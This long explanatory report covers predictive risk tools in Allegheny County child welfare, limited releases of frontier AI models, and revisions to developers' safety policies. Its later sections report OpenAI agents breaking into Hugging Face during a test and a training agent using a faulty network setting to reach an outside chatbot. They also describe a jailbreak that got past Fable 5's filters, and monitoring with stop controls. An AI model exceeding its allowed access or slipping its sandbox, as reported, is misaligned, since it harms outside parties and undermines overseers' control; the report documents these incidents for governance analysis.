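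Workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. If the true score was in the "mandatory" range, they were about as likely to investigate when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was not.

Staff were less successful at catching scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that the software labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. Some of those investigations were probably justified, because a child whose true score was 17 could still be in danger. But below the highest scores, staff showed little sign of noticing an overestimate. They were therefore better at protecting children whose scores were too low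 than at sparing families unnecessary investigations.

The investigations that followed support the workers' judgement. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case in more than half of those the software had underrated, and in 15 percent of the others. The investigators had not seen any scores, so they could not have been following the tool.

This result may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute it partly to workers' access to the original records and partly to their experience of making these decisions without a score. They ask whether people hired after 2016 would do as well, a question that matters more after ten years of staff turnover. Even in the early surveys, over 60 percent of screeners said they rarely or never searched further when a score was high. Some said this was because they had already checked the records, and others because the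 score used the same data.

Later interviews, summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, suggest that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of overriding it. They also did not know how it weighed the data. The department planned a training module for new staff and feedback on their overrides.

Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. If Allegheny's screeners behave similarly, extending the low-risk default to a score of 12 could matter a good deal, because it turns a score they might have ignored into a recommendation they must override to decide otherwise.

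### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Hao-Fei Cheng and others reported in 2022 that workers reduced racial disparities in the tool's results. After the county supplied corrected data, the same team repeated the analysis for 35,697 children reported between August 2016 and May 2018 and published the new figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

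| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Full automation would have more than doubled the gap under a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a high score. That policy would have covered 58 percent of all children, which is more than workers investigated and more than the county ever proposed. A stricter cut-off would have given a different gap. The comparison also concerns the first version of the tool, which included a second model that predicted whether somebody would report the child again. The county later dropped that model, partly because it tended to over-represent Black children.

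The first and last rows show that the gap hardly changed when workers began using the tool. Critics can therefore be right that the scores are more unequal than workers' decisions, even if the tool did not make those decisions more unequal. The researchers withdrew one of their original findings, that the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it. On the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4 percent of children and the workers for 50.4 percent, and the researchers no longer conclude that either was more accurate.

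#### The county's impact evaluations

Stanford University researchers carried out both impact evaluations. The first, from 2019, compared about 31,000 children reported before the launch with 34,000 reported afterwards. The county did not investigate a larger share of children overall, but more of those it investigated turned out to need help. The researchers found no evidence that individual screeners had become more consistent, which was one of the tool's aims. However, they had only 11 screeners to compare, so they could have detected only a very large change.

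The second evaluation covers reports from October 2019 to March 2021. Its comparison group is the reports that state law requires the county to investigate, because the tool cannot affect those. The share of investigated children for whom investigators opened a case fell by 20 percent, for example, but it also fell by 18.4 percent in the comparison group, so something other than the tool probably caused most of the decline.

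The results on racial disparities are favourable but less certain than the county implies. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (September 2023), reports that the gap between Black and white children narrowed by 32 percent for investigations, 92 percent for opened cases and 100 percent for removals from home. Only the result for opened cases was statistically significant, and the pandemic began partway through the period studied. The department's 2024 paper repeats all three percentages without saying that only one was statistically significant, under a heading that says the tool is reducing disparities.

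Other research has similar findings. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) study the same tool in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. The county's summary of an earlier draft of that paper lists statistically significant reductions in all three gaps. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child protection risk score, found that giving workers the score reduced unwarranted racial differences in investigations of low-risk children.

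### Scoring the families of newborns

In September 2020 the county fully launched Hello Baby, a voluntary support programme for families with newborns. Every family can use a helpline and other basic services. A model picks out families for visits from a neighbourhood centre and, for roughly the 5 percent with the greatest predicted need, help from a social worker and a family specialist. The county reaches out early because in half of the local cases where abuse or neglect killed or seriously injured a child, nobody had ever reported the family.

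The screening tool scores people only after someone has reported them, whereas Hello Baby scores every new family that does not opt out. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) explains that parents hear about the programme at the hospital and then receive a postcard. They have two weeks to opt out before the county runs the model. A parent who overlooks the postcard therefore counts as having agreed, but can still refuse the services.

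The model predicts whether a court will order the child's removal before the age of three, which is nearly the same outcome that the screening tool predicts. About 20 percent of children in its highest-risk group would go on to be removed. Offering the other families nappies and housing advice they don't need does little harm, but an investigator who saw the same prediction could easily treat those parents unfairly.

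The county has promised that child welfare staff will never have access to the score. Michael Veale, one of two outside reviewers, recommended a binding public pledge that the system's purposes would not expand without a clear process. The county made a public pledge in its FAQ, but in its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020), it referred the recommendation to a local task force and named nothing that would make the pledge legally binding.

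The two documents also conflict on storage. In the first, the county promises not to keep the information the model generates, on paper or electronically. The second says databases covering everyone with a score will be kept permanently for research and validation, and only analysts will have access. Keeping scores for evaluation is reasonable, but it means the data would already exist if a later administration wanted to use them for investigations.

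Hello Baby is better described as a new programme than as function creep. The county gave it a separate model and name, commissioned two reviews, consulted community groups and announced it openly, so it was not the imperceptible change that Koops defines as function creep. It still greatly extended the county's use of prediction, and according to the county's *Hello Baby* page, the idea dates to 2015, when officials were planning the screening tool. In practice, the programme is also not fully separate from child protection. The county expected about 40 percent of families in the most intensive tier to have an active child welfare case already, and the professionals who visit must report any maltreatment they see.

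There is still little evidence on whether the programme helps families. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), who developed the model, argue in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* that simpler eligibility rules include many low-risk families, which makes prevention expensive and hard to evaluate. At a conference in January 2026, the programme's evaluators, Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026), presented a study of its effect on contact with child protective services. The county still promises on its page to share evaluation results when they are available.

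### Poverty, disability and the federal inquiry

Critics mainly object that the data come largely from poor people, Fortune (2023) reports. County records show a family's use of a public clinic but not therapy it pays for privately. The county replies that using a service does not by itself raise a score, and that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45 percent of families under the first version. The second version left out benefits data because the format of the records had changed, not in response to critics. It still used jail and juvenile probation records.

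For Hello Baby, the county removed one source of bias by excluding data that cover only people on low incomes. TalkPoverty (2019) objects that the remaining records, such as those on homelessness and jail, could in theory include anyone but still disproportionately involve poor people and people of colour.

The screening tool may predict what the child welfare system will do rather than what will happen to a child. To address this concern, the developers compared scores with hospital records. Children in the high-risk group had 1.46 times the odds of a hospital visit for an abusive injury, which suggests that the score reflects real danger. But the figure was 1.60 for children who were not Black and 1.23 for Black children, so a high score was a weaker sign of injury for Black children, who received more high scores.

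The disability complaint has gone furthest. The Associated Press found that influential child welfare tools specifically flag whether parents have disabilities. In Allegheny County, Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who have developmental disabilities, took their baby daughter to hospital because she was refusing to eat, and the county placed her in foster care. Youth Today reports that the couple wondered whether the tool had singled them out, and that the Justice Department was investigating whether it discriminated against disabled people or other protected groups. Their lawyer, Robin Frank, filed a complaint for them and filed or assisted with similar claims for two other families, which concerned mental health conditions and addiction, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*

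The second version of the tool dropped most mental health variables after the county's diagnosis categories changed. It kept two, whether a person had ever used mental health services and how recently, and the developers planned to restore others. Erin Dalton, the department's director, defended the tool to reporters, saying workers should not have to make 14,000 to 16,000 of these decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information", according to an account carried by NCJA. That is a good argument for giving workers better information, but it does not settle whether a parent's disability should count against them.

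The Justice Department does not appear to have announced a finding by late 2026. The override is the county's main protection for a disabled parent whose score is too high, but the study of the technical fault found that workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high than ones that were too low.

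## Limited first releases of frontier AI models

Allegheny County restricts what its staff may do with a risk score, but developers of frontier models have more often restricted who can use a model, because they fear what outsiders might do with it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did it with models that can find software flaws and work out how to exploit them.

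An access limit is hard to get around because people without access cannot use the model at all, but developers usually intend to lift it. Once they do, the public's protection depends on what replaces it, such as identity checks, filters on the model's answers, user monitoring, or a public version without the most dangerous abilities.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI worried people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, including fake news articles and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution, while others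 thought it was a publicity stunt.

The company decided in May to release the model in stages, which it had not planned at first. It then released a larger version about every three months while sharing the biggest ones with selected researchers.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) | Evidence OpenAI cited |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | None from use; it held back the larger versions as a precaution |
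| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2; outside researchers had begun to study its effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found the text only slightly more credible; no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI learned a lot in those nine months, though much of it was not reassuring. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small increase from August as a reason to release the full model, but the increase from May was 0.84. A developer that compares each version only with the one before can justify a large change through a series of small ones.

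Other findings supported caution. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate to be usable. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts are machine-written, and a detector is right 95 percent of the time about both machine-written and human-written posts. It catches 950 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,950 that people wrote, so fewer than one flag in 50 is correct.

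OpenAI released the full model in November anyway. Others had published larger models by then, and the company wanted to complete its plan so that later developers could use it as a test case. The access limit counts as dropped, because nothing of similar strength replaced it. But OpenAI made the change openly, gave its evidence, and kept its promise to review the policy after six months.

### Anthropic's Mythos Preview

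On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Among other things, it had found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms of the scheme:

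- Partners would use the model for defensive security work and, as far as they could, share what they learned.
- Anthropic would pay for up to $100 million of usage.
- It would report publicly within 90 days on the lessons and on the flaws fixed.
- It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. Models of the same class would follow only once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs, and it would first try those safeguards on a less capable model.

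OpenAI took a different approach that spring. Neowin reports that it opened a security version of GPT-5.4 to thousands of developers, and that its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gave verified users more help with security work. This was easier for OpenAI because it had adapted an existing model, whereas Anthropic was deciding whether to release a new one.

Anthropic reported well within its 90 days. By 22 May, according to its update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements. In both announcements it said that no AI company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards good enough for a general release. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also predicts that many other companies will have comparable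 models within six to 12 months.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the June ban

On 9 June, one week after that second announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to launching a public version. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June. Even so, outsiders could not have guessed from its statement that day that a general release was a week away.

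The public version is called Claude Fable 5. Existing Glasswing partners could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted. For Fable 5, Anthropic replaced the access limit with several protections:

- **Filters:** Separate AI systems, called classifiers, look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If one triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.
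- **A safety margin:** Anthropic set the filters to catch some requests that are probably harmless. They triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.
- **Monitoring:** Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests.
- **Trusted access:** Approved security organisations and biology researchers could get versions with some of the filters off.

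Anthropic cited outside tests as evidence that the filters were ready. Testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, without finding one. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief session. Anthropic thinks complete resistance is probably impossible and aims to make such techniques slow and difficult to find.

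On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow weakness should not be grounds for recalling a commercial model, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry.

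The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and had written code showing how an attacker could exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the ban, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

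On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at over 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless coding work. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, may have returned first because officials found it easier to trust a list of known organisations than a filter that anyone in the world could attack.

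After the ban, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much new ability a technique gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. If developers and governments agreed on a score that justifies withdrawing a model, they could apply it when the next jailbreak is reported, rather than arguing about it while the model is offline, as they had to in June.

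Anthropic has kept the two versions separate. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Fable 5.1 was open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 was open only to vetted partners. In October Anthropic introduced a three-tier programme through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer filters. Their access thus depends less on an invitation from Anthropic and more on passing its checks.

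### The voluntary review and GPT-5.6 Sol

Ten days before the ban, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order on early government access to powerful models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text, which provides for three steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
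2. A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners who get early access.

The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that the White House postponed a planned signing over concerns about American competitiveness. Under the order, the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, although press accounts often describe the period as a review before public release. The public could therefore wait considerably longer.

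Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme. On 4 August, a few days after that deadline, companies were in Washington reviewing a draft, and Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Keeping the test secret makes sense, since publishing it could reveal what the government knows about cyberattacks. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify because it prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat rival companies alike.

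OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went through a government review while the scheme was still unfinished. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 unnamed customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as if OpenAI simply told the government who they were. However, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as reportedly telling staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". If so, officials had more power over individual customers than the joint selection in the order suggests.

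OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days later. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) identifies the reviewer as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and calls GPT-5.6 the first US frontier model launched under a government-managed access list. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Neither side appears to have published a list of the changes, so outsiders cannot judge whether the review made the model safer.

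The remaining protections were in place before the public launch. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse prohibited requests. Filters could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation, and flagged activity could lead to a review of the whole account. OpenAI also cited tests in which Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own, which kept it below the "Critical" level in the company's safety policy.

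#### Whether government approval should become normal

OpenAI accepted the limited preview as a short-term step towards a wider release, but argued that government control of access should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The point about defenders is a good one, because a hospital or water company that was not among the 20 customers had to wait while attackers kept working with older tools. But OpenAI also earns more from an earlier release, and no developer should be the only judge of its own safeguards.

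Supporters of the review say outsiders should examine a model that can find software flaws or help design a biological weapon before it reaches the public. Critics object mainly to how the government conducted the review. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were choosing who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process that is set in law and based on technical facts. The June ban fell well short of this, since the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern.

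### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4

OpenAI planned to withhold some abilities of its next major model from the public for longer. On 1 September it announced that the model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI would soon release the model broadly but reserve its most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers.

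OpenAI warned that its monitoring could mistakenly slow or stop work unrelated to security, particularly long tasks that the model carries out by itself. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while a task running through the API would stop. The company also acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work.

Limiting who can use a model does not prevent harm that begins inside the company developing it. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test for which OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in, and has since strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its models.

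Google followed on 30 September by withholding Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public "for now" (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It also released Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected users first. The public still could not use Carbon on 28 October, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first in its index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

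### What became of each limit

| Safeguard | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 for selected researchers only | OpenAI published it after nine months | Dropped |
| Mythos-class models for vetted organisations only | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with filters, after 63 days | Weakened |
| Mythos 5, with cyber filters off, for vetted organisations only | Government ban from 12 June; access for selected US organisations from 26 June; its successor was still restricted in October | Kept |
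| No foreign nationals on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Anthropic could not check nationality and suspended everyone | Never in working order |
| GPT-5.6 Sol for approved customers only | OpenAI opened it to all after 13 days | Dropped |
| GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities for a small group only | OpenAI planned a broad release without them | Kept in the release plan |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon for selected users only | Limits in place on 30 September and 28 October respectively | Kept at those dates |

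Fable 5 comes closest to "replaced by an equivalent". Anthropic built its filters to replace the access limit, and they performed well in tests. They still do not protect people quite as well, because someone without access to a model cannot try to get past its filters, and the Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's within days. The loss of protection may be small, and millions of people gained a useful model. GPT-5.6 Sol had its filters and customer list in place together, and no new safeguard is known to have replaced the list when it ended.

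### What the limited stage achieved

Anthropic's main argument for restricting Mythos Preview was that defenders needed time to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Some partners used the time well. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much less well. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and by 22 May the numbers stood as follows:

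- The model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws.
- Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious.
- Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the software.
- Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14 percent.

If the confirmed share held for the rest, the projects contained nearly 3,900 serious flaws, of which maintainers had fixed about 2 percent. Anthropic attributes the low figure to recent reports, patches it probably missed, and overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. The software industry normally allows 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but only 63 passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5. That was too short for much of this work, which was limited more by volunteers' time than by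 access to the model. Because so many flaws remained unfixed, the filters on Fable 5 mattered more.

The security writer Schneier is more sceptical in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He calls the project "a fantastic PR move", finds the low number of patches suspicious, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla's results are evidence against that last claim, though its staff may also have searched harder the second time. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks, which suggests an advance in carrying out attacks as well as in finding flaws.

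Schneier's complaint about withheld details is stronger. Anthropic had good reason not to publish unfixed flaws, but outsiders therefore had to rely on its totals. The security company VulnCheck has since compared some of the findings with maintainers' verdicts. One set included three false positives, an ordinary bug and a single confirmed vulnerability. These few cases are weak evidence about the project as a whole, and Anthropic's reviewers rejected only 9 percent of the findings they checked. But they confirmed only 62 percent as serious, so the model's severity ratings were fairly often too high.

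Limited release was less useful for finding faults in the safeguards. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview for months, but the public model had new filters that the partners had not tested. Hired testers examined those filters before the launch, and the Amazon report that led to the ban came to light only afterwards. OpenAI did run Sol's filters during its preview, and said it wanted to learn whether they interfered with normal work. About 20 customers could help answer that in 13 days, but they were much less likely to show how the filters would withstand determined attackers, because the government had helped choose them for being trustworthy.

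The limits also gave defenders only a short lead. On 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit flaws, while producing about a third as much text. This was only one benchmark, and Sol had failed to build a full browser attack. But by September OpenAI had Astra, which it said could attack well-protected systems unaided. At least one rival had caught up sooner than the six to 12 months Anthropic had forecast.

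An access limit can still be useful after a rival catches up if the rival sets a similar limit, as OpenAI did with Astra and Google did with Gemini 4. Open-weight models are a harder problem because their developers cannot restrict or monitor anyone who has downloaded them. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could reproduce the findings in the Amazon report. Those findings were routine flaws, so reproducing them does not show that Kimi K2.7 matched Mythos at the hardest attacks. But the ban took Fable 5 away from its users for 19 days over something that anyone could already do with a free, downloadable model.

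## Testing commitments by frontier AI developers and their revision

Frontier AI developers have made promises about whether to train or release a model at all. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Each company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities and to have protections ready before further training or release. These promises resemble the terms of a pilot because the companies made them when their models were weaker and earned far less money.

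### How a safety policy works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still the current version in early December. It has four capability thresholds, the first of which concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons:

1. Anthropic describes the ability that would call for stronger protection. Here it is a model that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
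2. Staff, and outside experts where appropriate, test how close the model comes to that description.
3. Anthropic applies the matching protections, which include filters on the model's answers, checks on users exempt from the filters, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.

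Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose much of the risk anyway.

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. It rated the model High for biological and chemical risks and for the ability to improve AI.

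The Preparedness Framework is voluntary (Fortune, 2026), although the EU AI Act requires frontier developers to have a policy of this kind. Both companies handle their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the Californian and European rules, while the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. A regulator may therefore be able to enforce the legal document but not every promise in the voluntary one.

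### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them in 2026.

| Subject | First version, 2023 | Version 3.4, 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause development and release if protections for the next level are not ready | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors; otherwise "strongly consider" pausing | Weakened |
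| Testing | Predefined tests after a set amount of growth in training, or three months of later improvements | A written risk assessment every three to six months, plus an extra one for a much more capable public model | Weakened |
| Outside review | Anthropic added outside expert input on its assessments only in 2024 | Compulsory in some cases; the trust can also request it; yearly outside check on procedure | Kept, and stricter |
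| Publication | Test results after release, where possible | Regular Risk Reports that disclose each redaction | Kept, and stricter |

Anthropic loosened its testing rules because it found that the three-month schedule pushed teams to test often instead of well, and that predefined tests could miss new dangers. But outsiders can check whether a company ran a test on time much more easily than they can judge whether its argument was sound. Anthropic also abandoned a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.

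Anthropic must arrange an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them.

The 2026 policy also introduced public goals, which Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. One was to build an automated system for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat everything participants in its reward programme had found. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October, almost three months ahead of schedule, though it judged the result itself.

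### The end of the unilateral promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without such protections. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

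Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and fix what had not. It argued mainly that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued with weak protections, it reasoned, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

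Two firm commitments to delay remain, and both apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

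Neither situation seems likely. Within 80 days, an OpenAI model matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one test of attacking software, so Anthropic can rarely be sure of a long lead, and a single careless competitor cancels the second commitment. Anthropic has made no firm promise for a close race in which only some companies are careful. It said it was preparing for this situation, in which stopping would hurt it most.

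Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that by the end of November 2026 Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, formerly its closest ally. Anthropic is right that pausing alone would not stop other developers. But it acknowledged in its new policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up its promise to pause because of a forecast. It could have kept the general rule and written an exception for reckless rivals. Anthropic made the change openly and explained it, which is different from quietly weakening a commitment, but it did not replace the promise with anything equally firm.

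### OpenAI's framework and the clause about rivals

OpenAI has rewritten its framework once, in April 2025, and has since added practices outside it.

| Subject | First version, 2023 | Late 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No further development if a model's risk stays critical after safeguards | Halt development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security | Replaced by an equivalent |
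| Testing | Tests at every doubling of effective computing power, in four areas including persuasion | Three areas, without persuasion; a safety review before staff use and again before release | Persuasion tests dropped; reviews stricter |
| Outside review | Independent audits of test results | Outside tests of the most capable models, and assessors working inside the company | Kept |
| Publication | Scorecard of each model's risks | Published test results for frontier models, and a process for disclosing incidents | Kept |

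The 2025 version includes an exception, of a kind Anthropic could have written, that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if rivals release high-risk AI. A news report from that April, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), links the exception to growing pressure on developers to release models quickly.

 

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. The release of a powerful open-weight model could meet this condition. OpenAI must first judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI alone decides whether it has met these conditions. As of late 2026, it does not appear to have used the clause.

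Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, and that most of it dated from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power.

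### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI's practice became stricter in 2026, mostly in response to failures. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training of its newest model for two weeks. It also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

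A second pause followed a smaller incident, described in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. On 20 September an agent in training used a faulty network setting to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this shortens only the last step, because someone still has to decide to give the order.

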